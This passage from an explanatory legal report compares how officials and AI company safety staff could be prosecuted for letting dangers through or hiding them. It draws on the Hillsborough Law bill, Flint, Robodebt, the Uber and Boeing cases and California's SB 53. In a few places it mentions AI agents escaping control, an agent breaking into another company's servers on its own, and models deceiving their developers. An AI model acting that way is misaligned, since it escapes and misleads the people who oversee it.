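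The minister who received the alert would also hold public office. In the Japanese blood case, the judges based Akihito Matsumura's duty partly on the health minister's emergency powers. British ministers have emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. These are powers, not duties, so an English judge would have to derive a duty from them, as the Japanese judges did, and clause 14 does not settle whether a judge may do that.

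### Could a private safety officer hold public office?

An ordinary employee of an AI company could not be prosecuted under the replacement for misconduct in public office. Schedule 4 lists ministers, civil servants, members of parliament, police officers, judges and councillors, among others. Its final catch-all paragraph applies only to bodies that the Crown, Parliament or ministers set up and whose members they mostly appoint, which OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The bill's duty to be candid with inquiries does extend to some private firms, as Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* points out, but clause 14 does not.

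The bill would still cover some privately employed people. It treats a person as working for a department if they are a contractor or an agency worker there, or if they "otherwise" exercise functions on its behalf. A safety officer on loan to the AI Security Institute would therefore hold public office while working there, and so might staff at an outside laboratory that tests models for a ministry. Ministers could also add posts to Schedule 4 by regulations, with the approval of both Houses. They could hardly call a company's own safety lead a holder of public office, but they might add the staff of licensed testing firms.

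Schedule 4 also includes people who guard or escort detainees, even if they work for a private company. A manager at a private prison might, for example, replace the hourly checks on suicidal prisoners with an AI camera system, knowing that it often fails to notice someone in trouble. That manager would hold a public office, have a fairly clear duty to keep prisoners alive, and know the risk. A prosecution like this is much more likely under clause 14 than one involving a chatbot. The safety lead at the company that made the cameras would not be prosecuted under that clause.

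### Clause 13

Clause 13 deals with officials who use their position to get a benefit for themselves or someone else, or to harm someone, when they know or ought to know that this is seriously improper. The maximum sentence is 10 years. Failing to use a power counts as using the position, and protecting someone's reputation counts as a benefit.

Under clause 13, prosecutors would not need to show a duty to prevent harm or any danger to life. So an institute official who hid a bad test result because the company had hinted at a job, or to spare a minister embarrassment, could be guilty even if clause 14 didn't apply. Jurors would have to consider how dishonest the official was, whether there was a conflict of interest, and how much anyone gained or lost. The case officer in the example gained nothing and would probably not be convicted.

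The two clauses leave a gap, because the old offence covers any sufficiently serious wilful neglect of an official's duties, while clause 14 covers only duties to prevent death or serious injury. An official whose job is to read test reports, who has no duty to prevent deaths, and who deliberately never reads one out of idleness might be guilty today but not under the bill. The ministry says the Law Commission's two proposed offences broadly replicate the common law, but the bill's versions don't seem to cover officials who are merely idle.

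### The bill in the House of Lords

The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a delay over whether it should cover the intelligence services. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks, but it was still in the Lords on 26 November, according to UK Parliament's official page on its progress, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026). The clauses described here are from the version that reached the Lords in July. The Lords have had a newer version since 21 October, so the wording may have changed.

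Ministers will choose when the new offences take effect after the bill becomes law. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, promised in December 2025 that the government would not delay, but she gave no timetable (Parallel Parliament, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, 2025). The old offence will apply to any conduct that begins before the start date, even if the conduct continues afterwards. An official who fails to act on an alarming test result this winter could therefore be prosecuted for the old offence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, however long the failure lasts.

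A unanimous vote can mean that few people looked hard for problems, and PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) makes a similar complaint in its title. Officials may become defensive. Like a safety officer with a veto, an AI regulator who risks 14 years in prison for missing a danger has a reason to ask for needless delays. The regulator also has a reason to copy every result to someone more senior. Some of this forwarding would be welcome, since the case officer should have forwarded the results. But a head of agency who receives hundreds of forwarded warnings a month may well miss an important one.

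The government replies in the ministry's notes that clause 14 will not cover honest mistakes or "finely balanced operational decisions", and that clause 13 will not cover routine decisions, including those that carry out a political mandate, unless they are seriously improper. The bill's wording mostly supports this. Someone who honestly misjudges a danger is not reckless, and a finely balanced decision does not fall far below the expected standard. The reassurance is weaker for an official who is honestly mistaken about whose job it was to act, because clause 14 applies to people who ought to have known of their duty. AI officials seem especially likely to make that mistake, since their roles are new and few of their duties are written down.

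The ministry also relies on the rule that prosecutions need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which is meant to keep out spurious claims against officials. According to its notes, though, an ordinary prosecutor can give consent on the Director's behalf. The rule will stop campaigners from bringing private prosecutions on their own, but it adds little protection when the prosecution service itself wants to bring the case.

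## Discretion, immunity and the record of prosecuting officials

British ministers say that the Hillsborough Law will not punish officials for finely balanced decisions. Officials in other countries have had no such promise, yet courts there rarely convict them for letting something dangerous go ahead, even where an offence clearly applies. The reasons vary widely from case to case.

### Choosing between two risks

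Some patients die of side effects if a medicines regulator approves a drug too early, and others die without the drug if approval comes too late. Prosecutors can identify the patients killed by side effects but hardly ever those who died because of a delay, so criminal trials deal only with early approval.

The regulator's case officer in the invented example had a choice of this kind. By the earlier estimate for someone who doubted the trial result, the chance of an attack that depended on the model was about one in ten a year. If each attack killed three people, a three-month delay would save on average

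0.10 × 0.25 × 3 = 0.075 lives

even if the company obeyed and no attacker turned to another model. Now suppose that the same model warns hospitals about dangerous drug combinations, and that the delay would cost one patient's life. On these numbers the officer was right not to ask for a delay, even though three people later died. The answer flips if the dangerous task could kill a thousand people, because the delay would then save 25 lives on average. So the argument in court might well be about the worst case, which the novice trial did not measure.

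Courts usually judge a considered choice by the standards of the profession, as the Italian appeal court did with the L'Aquila scientists. The case officer made no such choice and only filed the results.

Officials also have no discretion to skip a step that the law requires. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from an oral vaccine sued the federal government. Victims can't normally sue the government over its officials' policy choices, but the US Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because the family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the test data that regulations required. No US regulation yet specifies what evidence officials must have before a general-purpose AI model goes on sale, so almost everything they decide about these models is discretionary.

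Officials also depend on other people's information. A regulator usually sees the tests the company chose to run, and a minister sees a summary of what the regulator saw, so each can truthfully say they trusted the person who briefed them.

### Immunity from lawsuits and immunity from prosecution

Officials are often immune from lawsuits. Someone harmed by a US federal employee's carelessness at work usually has to sue the government, not the employee. State and local officials accused of violating constitutional rights have "qualified immunity", which protects them from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. In Britain, the law protects the Financial Conduct Authority and its staff from damages claims unless they acted in bad faith. The usual justification is that officials who could lose their homes over a decision would be too timid.

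Immunity from civil lawsuits does not by itself protect officials from criminal prosecution. In 1976 the US Supreme Court gave prosecutors complete immunity from civil lawsuits over how they conduct their cases, but said in the same judgment that they could still face criminal charges.

Immunity from prosecution is rarer. In the Netherlands and France it protects the state itself, and a few of the highest officeholders in some countries also have some immunity. Since 2024, former US presidents have been at least presumptively immune for their official acts. French ministers answer for official acts only before a special court made up mostly of members of parliament. In 1999 that court found a former health minister, Edmond Hervé, guilty over HIV-contaminated blood but imposed no penalty.

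### When a state charges a federal official

David Terry, a former California judge, had threatened Supreme Court justice Stephen Field, and in August 1889 a deputy US marshal, David Neagle, was guarding Field. Terry found Field at breakfast in a railway dining room and struck him. Neagle shot Terry dead, and California charged Neagle with murder.

In *In re Neagle* (1890), the US Supreme Court held that California could not try Neagle because federal law had authorised him to protect a Supreme Court justice and he had done "no more than what was necessary and proper". The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and a hostile state could otherwise stop the federal government from working by jailing its staff.

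Judges today ask whether federal law authorised the official's conduct, and then whether the official honestly and reasonably believed it was necessary. The official can first move the case from state to federal court, where a judge can end it before trial.

Disputed facts can defeat the immunity. In 1992 an FBI sniper, Lon Horiuchi, killed Vicki Weaver, who was unarmed, during a siege at Ruby Ridge, Idaho. A county prosecutor charged him with involuntary manslaughter. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled by six votes to five that the case could go to trial, but a new county prosecutor dropped it and the court then withdrew its ruling.

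The rule matters for AI because state attorneys general, such as those of Florida and Arizona, have opened criminal investigations. If Florida charged a tester at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation over a report that missed a danger, the tester could probably get the case dismissed before trial if the mistake was honest. A tester who altered a result in return for a job offer could not, because no federal law authorises that. Staff at OpenAI or Anthropic can't normally claim this protection.

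Federal prosecutors could still bring charges, but they would be prosecuting their own government's staff for doing its work. If Congress gave federal officials the power to block models, as Dario Amodei proposes, those officials would have the most power over AI in the United States, and the prosecutors most interested in AI would be largely unable to charge them.

### Flint, Michigan

A state official charged by the same state has no such protection. In April 2014 the city of Flint, then run by a state-appointed manager, began taking its water from the Flint River to save money. The city did not treat the water to stop corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into people's tap water. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people catch from contaminated water droplets, made about 90 people ill in 2014 and 2015 and killed at least 12.

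Prosecutors said Nick Lyon, who ran Michigan's health department, knew of the outbreak by January 2015, but the public heard about it only a year later. In June 2017 prosecutors charged him with involuntary manslaughter over the death of Robert Skidmore, aged 85, and later added a second death to the case. The defence said Lyon had relied on his experts, who were still looking for the source. Causation was also disputed, because Skidmore fell ill in June 2015 and died of heart failure six months later.

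In August 2018 a judge ordered Lyon to stand trial. That decision required only probable cause, a far lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. In June 2019, under a new attorney general, prosecutors dropped the case against Lyon and seven others and restarted the investigation, saying that the earlier team had not gathered all the evidence.

By then seven of the 15 people charged had made deals to plead no contest to misdemeanours, which meant accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. Some of the misdemeanours had little to do with the water. Liane Shekter-Smith, the state's former head of drinking water, pleaded no contest to disturbing a public meeting. None of the seven went to prison, and the courts later cleared their records.

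In a second, more ambitious round, prosecutors announced charges in January 2021 against nine people, including the former governor, Rick Snyder, who was charged with neglect of duty. Lyon and the state's chief medical executive, Eden Wells, each faced nine counts of involuntary manslaughter. But the prosecutors had taken the unusual route of using a Michigan law that let a single judge act as a "one-man grand jury", hear witnesses in secret and order arrests. They had the judge issue the indictments as well.

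In June 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held unanimously that state law did not allow a judge to issue the indictments in the Flint water cases, and that the defendants had a right to a public preliminary hearing. Lower courts then dismissed the charges and refused to let prosecutors use them as the basis for new ones. The last appeals failed in autumn 2023, and the attorney general's office announced the end of the prosecutions.

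No jury in the Flint cases decided whether a health director who knows of a deadly outbreak and tells nobody is guilty of manslaughter. Neither the strength of the evidence nor immunity decided the outcome. In a 2019 civil suit, a federal appeals court had refused qualified immunity to several of the Flint officials. Akihito Matsumura's conviction in Japan stood, and it remains a much better guide to what a court might do on such facts.

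### France: a higher bar for people, a lower one for agencies

In the 1990s French courts convicted several mayors over accidents they had not directly caused, and small-town politicians complained that anyone who held office risked a criminal record. Parliament responded in July 2000 with a law named after its sponsor, Senator Pierre Fauchon.

The Fauchon law applies to crimes of carelessness, such as involuntary manslaughter. Someone who directly causes a death can still be guilty through ordinary negligence. Someone who only helped to create the situation, or failed to prevent it, is guilty only if they:

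- broke a specific safety duty laid down by statute or regulation, in a manifestly deliberate way; or
- committed a serious and clear-cut fault (*faute caractérisée*) that exposed others to a particularly grave risk of which they could not have been unaware.

Nearly every official who approves something, or fails to stop it, is an indirect cause of any harm that results. French courts must also consider the powers and resources the defendant actually had, which helps an official with a large caseload and no veto.

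The law was two weeks old when an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris, killing 113 people. A metal strip on the runway had burst one of its tyres, and debris struck a fuel tank. Tyres had burst on Concordes before, and in 1979 the fragments had pierced a wing. Prosecutors charged Claude Frantzen, a former senior official at the civil aviation authority, with manslaughter for not acting on such warnings. The court acquitted Frantzen in December 2010. It convicted Continental Airlines, whose plane had dropped the strip, and one of its mechanics, but an appeal court overturned those convictions in 2012.

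The higher standard of fault doesn't apply to companies and public agencies. Ordinary negligence is enough to convict them even if they caused the harm indirectly, and this decided who paid in the Mediator case. Mediator was a diabetes drug that doctors also prescribed for weight loss. It damaged heart valves and probably killed hundreds of people, perhaps as many as 2,000, before the French medicines agency suspended it in 2009, years after the first warnings.

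In March 2021 a Paris court convicted the manufacturer, Servier, of aggravated deception and manslaughter. It also fined the medicines agency €303,000 for manslaughter and injury through negligence. The agency could stand trial because it is a separate legal body, unlike a ministry, which is part of the French state. Some former officials and experts were tried over conflicts of interest, but no individual official was tried for the deaths.

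The fine publicly established that the agency had failed, but it was paid from public funds, and the staff who had let the drug stay on sale lost nothing. The French approach seems sensible where a failure built up over many years and involved many officials. It is a poor answer when one identifiable official read the warning and suppressed it, although the second part of the Fauchon test would still allow that official to be prosecuted.

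### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. It often demanded the whole sum because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it selected applications for checking with a self-learning algorithm that raised the risk scores of applicants without Dutch nationality. Families lost homes and jobs. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

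In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted wrongly towards one large group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

The finance ministry reported the tax authority to prosecutors in 2020 for possible discrimination and for *knevelarij*, a form of extortion in which an official demands money knowing that it isn't owed. In January 2021 the prosecutors declined to open an investigation. They saw no sign of extortion. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule for much of the period, changing its position only in October 2019, so officials had some reason to believe that the money was owed.

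The prosecutors concluded that they could not charge the tax authority with discrimination because it is part of the state, which is immune from prosecution under Dutch case law. They also found no basis for charging individuals. The state's immunity can extend to officials who carry out a task that only the state may perform, such as collecting taxes. In 2015, the senate rejected a bill to abolish the immunity.

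Administrative fines were still possible. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, so one public body paid another, as in the Mediator case.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also demanded money that people didn't owe. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed that they had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits from January to June. The system would assume that they had earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and had failed to report A$13,000. Unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old, they would receive a bill.

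Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019 and was linked to a number of suicides. The government took A$11,500 overnight from the bank account of one of those affected, Felicity de Somerville, although she had agreed to a payment plan.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. Holmes found that the scheme broke social security law from the start and remarked on "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality", a passage quoted in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred several people for investigation. Three ministers, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, recalled in *Statement on the NACC's Operation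 Myrtleford report* that Holmes wanted the chapter sealed to avoid prejudicing any prosecution.

Six of the referrals went to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024 it declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction (The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*). An inspector then found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of the six. A retired High Court judge reconsidered the referrals, and an investigation began in April 2025.

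The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), in March 2026. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people.

Mark Withnell was a senior manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 Withnell told Social Services officials that a revised plan would not use averaging. Kilgour concluded that Withnell knew this was false. His department could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, but the plan called for about 867,000 over three years, and the promised savings of A$1.2 billion depended on averaging the income of everyone who didn't reply. Kilgour was not satisfied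 that Withnell also meant to mislead the cabinet, because colleagues may by then have persuaded him that the scheme was legal.

In 2017, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, misled the Ombudsman, an independent official investigating complaints about the scheme. She left the 2014 legal advice out of one reply and made misleading statements about it in the next. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it ran until 2019.

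One of the four people cleared was Scott Morrison, who as social services minister took the plan to a cabinet committee and later became prime minister. An early paper advised him that the plan needed new legislation, but the final version stated that it didn't. Holmes thought he should have asked why. Kilgour disagreed, because officials often settled such differences while a plan developed, the heads of both departments had vouched for the final version, and the plan was one of 51 proposals from the same portfolio. Kilgour added that if Morrison had asked, his officials would probably have told him that they now understood the law better.

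The last point is weaker than it looks. It shows that one question might not have stopped the scheme, but a minister who pressed for an explanation might have sent someone back to the lawyers. Kilgour accepts elsewhere that competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme unless Parliament changed the law. Still, the issue was dishonesty, and a busy minister who trusts a signed document is not being dishonest. A prosecutor would face the same difficulty in convicting a minister responsible for AI who relied on a testing institute's summary.

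### Why nobody faced charges over Robodebt

The commission identified two offences that might apply to Withnell and Wilson, dishonestly influencing a public official and knowingly giving false or misleading information. Under the law at the time, the first carried up to five years in prison and the second up to one. The commission did not refer either case to prosecutors, reasoning that the admissions the two made in its investigation can't be used against them in a criminal trial. It considered their evidence to the royal commission usable, but not enough without the admissions. Earlier drafts of the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), released under freedom of information, give the same reason.

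Another kind of immunity covers a person's answers rather than the person. An anti-corruption commission can force people to answer questions, and in return the law stops prosecutors from using the answers. The public learned in detail what Withnell and Wilson had done partly because the two could not be convicted on their answers.

The Australian Federal Police also looked into a claim that a witness had lied to the royal commission. They reported in *Update on Robodebt allegations* that there was too little admissible evidence that the witness had intended to mislead. In March 2026 the attorney-general told parliament that every investigation arising from the royal commission was finished. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

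Prosecutors would have struggled to find a suitable offence for most of the people Holmes criticised, who had failed to check whether the scheme was legal or had not wanted to know. Australia's main federal offence of abusing public office requires an intention to dishonestly gain a benefit or cause harm. Kilgour accepted that there had been "serious maladministration" but held that this is not the same as corruption.

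Holmes thought that elements of misfeasance in public office "appear to exist", according to van Rijswijk and Crofts (2023). Misfeasance is a civil wrong in which an official knowingly or recklessly exceeds their powers and harms someone. It leads to damages, not prison, and the government usually pays them. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. The Public Service Commission also found that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, but the maximum penalty for a serving official is dismissal.

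### What would have changed the result

| Case | What prevented a conviction of an official | What might have changed that |
|---|---|---|
| Flint | Procedure: the judge had no power to indict | A preliminary hearing, followed by a trial with causation still in dispute |
| Concorde | The official's fault was not grave enough for an indirect cause | The law before July 2000, if the court had found ordinary negligence |
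| Mediator | Only the agency stood trial over the deaths | Proof of a serious fault by one named official |
| Dutch benefits | Immunity for the tax authority, and no sign that officials knew the money wasn't owed | Ending the immunity, though mainly for the authority itself |
| Robodebt: Withnell and Wilson | Proof: the key admissions were unusable | A police investigation before the compulsory hearings |
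| Robodebt: those who never checked the law | No fitting offence | A crime of serious neglect that doesn't require a corrupt motive |

Australia might not fill the last gap by copying the Hillsborough Law, because staff who calculate benefits may have no duty to prevent death or serious injury.

The case officer in the invented example would have different protection in each country. In the US, a federal official charged by a state would argue that receiving and filing test results was their job under federal law. The judge would then ask whether they could reasonably have believed that filing was enough. In France, the officer would be at most an indirect cause, so prosecutors would need to show a serious fault and a grave risk that the officer could not have been unaware of. Prosecutors could argue this if the officer had read the results, but it would be very hard otherwise. They could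 charge the regulator itself with ordinary negligence if it was a separate legal body. In Australia, the officer might be safest if a public inquiry questioned them under compulsion before the police did.

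## Concealing a danger and speaking out about it

Australia's anti-corruption commission found that two people acted corruptly over Robodebt by misleading other officials, and cleared the minister who had taken the scheme to a cabinet committee. American safety staff also seem more likely to face charges for hiding a danger than for allowing one, although nobody appears to have counted the cases.

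The reasons for charging a lie about a danger, rather than the decision that created it, are mostly practical. Many people contribute to a decision to release a risky product, and the defence can usually find an expert who would have done the same. A lie normally has one author and appears in a dated document, which prosecutors can compare with what the author knew that day. Nobody has to have been hurt, so there is no dispute about causation, and jurors don't have to decide how much risk was too much. The drawback is that the charge falls on whoever wrote the document, who may not be the person who made the dangerous decision.

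### The American offences

Four federal crimes matter most to a safety officer.

- **False statements.** Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can get five years in prison. The statement need not be under oath, and no official has to believe it. Concealing a fact counts too, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose it.
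- **Obstruction of an agency proceeding.** Prosecutors have to prove that a proceeding was pending, that the defendant knew about it, and that the defendant corruptly tried to impede it. The usual maximum is also five years.
- **Falsifying records.** Congress added this offence in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. It applies to anyone who alters a document to impede a federal investigation, even one that hasn't begun, and carries up to 20 years.
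- **Misprision of a felony**, which means hiding someone else's serious crime. The defendant must know of the felony, fail to tell the authorities and take some active step to conceal it, so silence alone is not enough. The maximum is three years.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, so an employee who sent it false results could commit a crime, even though companies share their models and results with it voluntarily.

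Misprision, the crime of concealing a felony, fits AI poorly. Releasing an unsafe model is not in itself a felony. If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers on its own, there may also be no felony to conceal, because software can't commit one.

Suppose the safety lead in the invented example edits the model's safety report before the release, deleting the trial figures and writing that the trial "found no statistically significant difference". That is literally true, because the one-in-twenty chance of getting such a result by luck counts only gaps in the model's favour. The usual test also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, which makes the chance about one in ten, and researchers normally want less than one in twenty. Most readers would still conclude that the model had not helped the novices.

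In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads. Many courts apply the same rule to false-statement charges, so careful wording might protect the lead from one, but changing twelve successes to six would be a lie.

### Joe Sullivan at Uber

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was already investigating the company over a 2014 data breach, and Sullivan testified to the agency about Uber's security. In October 2016 hackers broke in the same way as in 2014 and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

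According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Sullivan's appeal, *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan and some colleagues tracked down the hackers, and Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the break-in as research under a programme that rewards outsiders for finding security flaws, and left out that the hackers had taken any data. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired him and made the breach public.

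A jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction and misprision in October 2022, and he lost his appeal in 2025. He had argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The judges did not need to decide whether that would be a defence, because Uber had such a duty and federal law treats someone who wilfully causes an offence as having committed it. A safety officer therefore can't always avoid liability by arguing that the duty to report falls on the company.

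Sullivan also pointed out that he had told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, about the breach. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick, and the judges found no legal support for Sullivan's defence. Warning the boss may be enough for an adviser whose only duty is to pass on a danger, but it doesn't help someone who then deceives a regulator about it.

Sullivan got three years' probation. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (May 2026), the judge warned that the next defendant in a similar case would go to prison, and said that "misguided loyalty to an employer" was no excuse. Sullivan, who asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, says he was just doing his job. The government replies that it evidently wasn't his job, because Uber fired him for it. That reply is weak, since the executive who fired him was not the one who had known about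 the agreement with the hackers.

The safety lead's liability would depend largely on whether a federal agency was already investigating the company. The judge told Sullivan's jurors that acting corruptly could include withholding information, so leaving the trial figures out of a reply to an investigator could be obstruction even if everything in the reply were true. Prosecutors would still have to prove an improper purpose.

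### Mark Forkner at Boeing

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX and dealt with the officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who decide how much training pilots need. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down. The officials left MCAS out of their training report because they believed it worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres.

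In November 2016 Forkner noticed in a simulator that MCAS also worked at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said he never corrected the mistake. In 2018 and 2019 two of the aircraft crashed after MCAS activated wrongly, killing 346 people.

In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted Forkner in less than two hours. The charge was wire fraud, so prosecutors had to prove a scheme to cheat the airlines that bought the aircraft, although the conversation at issue was with training officials. The defence said that Boeing's engineers had not told Forkner about the change to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. The jurors gave no reasons, but his use of the word "unknowingly" probably weakened the prosecution's case.

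A safety lead who signs an honest report and later learns that it was wrong would be in a position similar to Forkner's. His acquittal doesn't make it safe to say nothing. A message saying "the report is wrong and we should leave it" would be much stronger evidence than Forkner's message, because it would show a decision to conceal the error. The lead's simplest protection is to send a correction.

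### Tim Brown at SolarWinds

In December 2020 the software company SolarWinds learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. In October 2023 the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), brought a civil suit accusing the company and its security chief, Tim Brown, of misleading investors. A statement on the company's website described good password rules and access controls, while internal presentations, some of them Brown's own, described serious weaknesses.

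In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about blog posts and podcasts that praised the company's security in general terms. He let the claim about the website statement go ahead against the company and Brown. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, saying only that it was exercising its discretion, so no court decided whether Brown had misled anyone.

The judge's distinction applies easily to AI safety reports. "We take safety seriously" is only boasting, but a statement of what a trial found is a specific claim that investors might rely on. Courts in fraud cases also punish half-truths, so the lead's careful wording would protect less against a fraud claim than against a false-statement charge. The end of the SEC's case suggests that fraud claims like this depend a good deal on who runs the agency.

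### False and missing statements under the AI laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids AI developers to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most powerful models. It also forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

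The word "misleading" covers the lead's edit much better than the federal offence does. But a catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the dangerous task could kill only a few people, the edited sentence would not be about catastrophic risk. The company would still break the law if its published framework contained the rule about delay and it falsely claimed to have followed it.

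SB 53 also covers omissions by requiring a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone's life is in imminent danger.

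The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The three deaths in the invented example might not count, and most escapes by AI agents might not either. OpenAI therefore did not necessarily break a reporting rule by publicly disclosing only some of the escapes it admitted to California's attorney general.

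The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording on false statements and allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Lawmakers cut its maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures before it took effect, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

California's and New York's AI laws penalise only the developer, but older laws might apply to employees. Knowingly filing a false document with a public office is a felony in California, and New York has a similar offence for someone who intends to defraud the state. A prosecutor could try to charge a person who falsified an incident report under either law, though none appears to have done so.

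### Clause 12 of the Hillsborough Law

Clause 12 of the British bill, which was still before the Lords in late November, would make it a crime for a public official to mislead the public. In the version that reached the Lords, published by UK Parliament, prosecutors would have to prove that the official:

- intended to mislead the public, or was reckless about it;
- was significantly or repeatedly dishonest about something of real public concern;
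- caused harm, contributed to it, or did something that could have caused it;
- departed significantly from the proper exercise of the job;
- knew, or ought to have known, that this was seriously improper.

The maximum sentence is two years, and a reasonable excuse is a defence. Harm includes distress and financial loss. Dishonesty includes "concealment" and "obfuscation", so a literally true statement could count as dishonest.

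The regulator's case officer only filed the results and told the public nothing. But if journalists asked about the model and the officer drafted a reply that the regulator had "no evidence of a problem", clause 12 might apply even if nobody believed the reply. In the L'Aquila case, by contrast, the Italian prosecutors had to show that particular victims had relied on an official's reassurance. An official who believed their own reassurance would not have been dishonest, however foolish the reassurance was.

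A company's safety lead is not a public official, but another part of the bill could apply. Clauses 2 to 5 require officials to be candid with public inquiries, and anyone who breaches this duty intending to impede an inquiry faces the same two-year maximum sentence. The duty also covers anyone who had a responsibility to the affected public under health and safety law. A minister confirmed in committee that it would cover people with a statutory health and safety obligation (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 4* (2025)). If a court held that the Health and Safety at Work Act covers what users do with a chatbot, a British safety lead who hid the trial from an inquiry into the deaths would commit a crime.

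### Protection for people who speak out

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million of equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the law gave him little protection because ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly cover people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried him and his colleagues were not yet illegal.

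SB 53 partly fixes this for staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to journalists or outside testing organisations. New York's RAISE Act has no such section, although the state's general whistleblower law covers substantial dangers to the public.

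The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Employees can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. They can go to the press if the authorities do nothing in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. An employer who punishes them afterwards has to prove it had another reason. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law, so a danger that involves no such breach may fall outside it. British law protects employees who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not it is illegal.

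The United States still has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former staff and contractors, and would let them report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger as a violation. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employees could not sign these rights away (congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

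The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes first. Democrats won both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Grassley, a Republican, would have to reintroduce it from the minority.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

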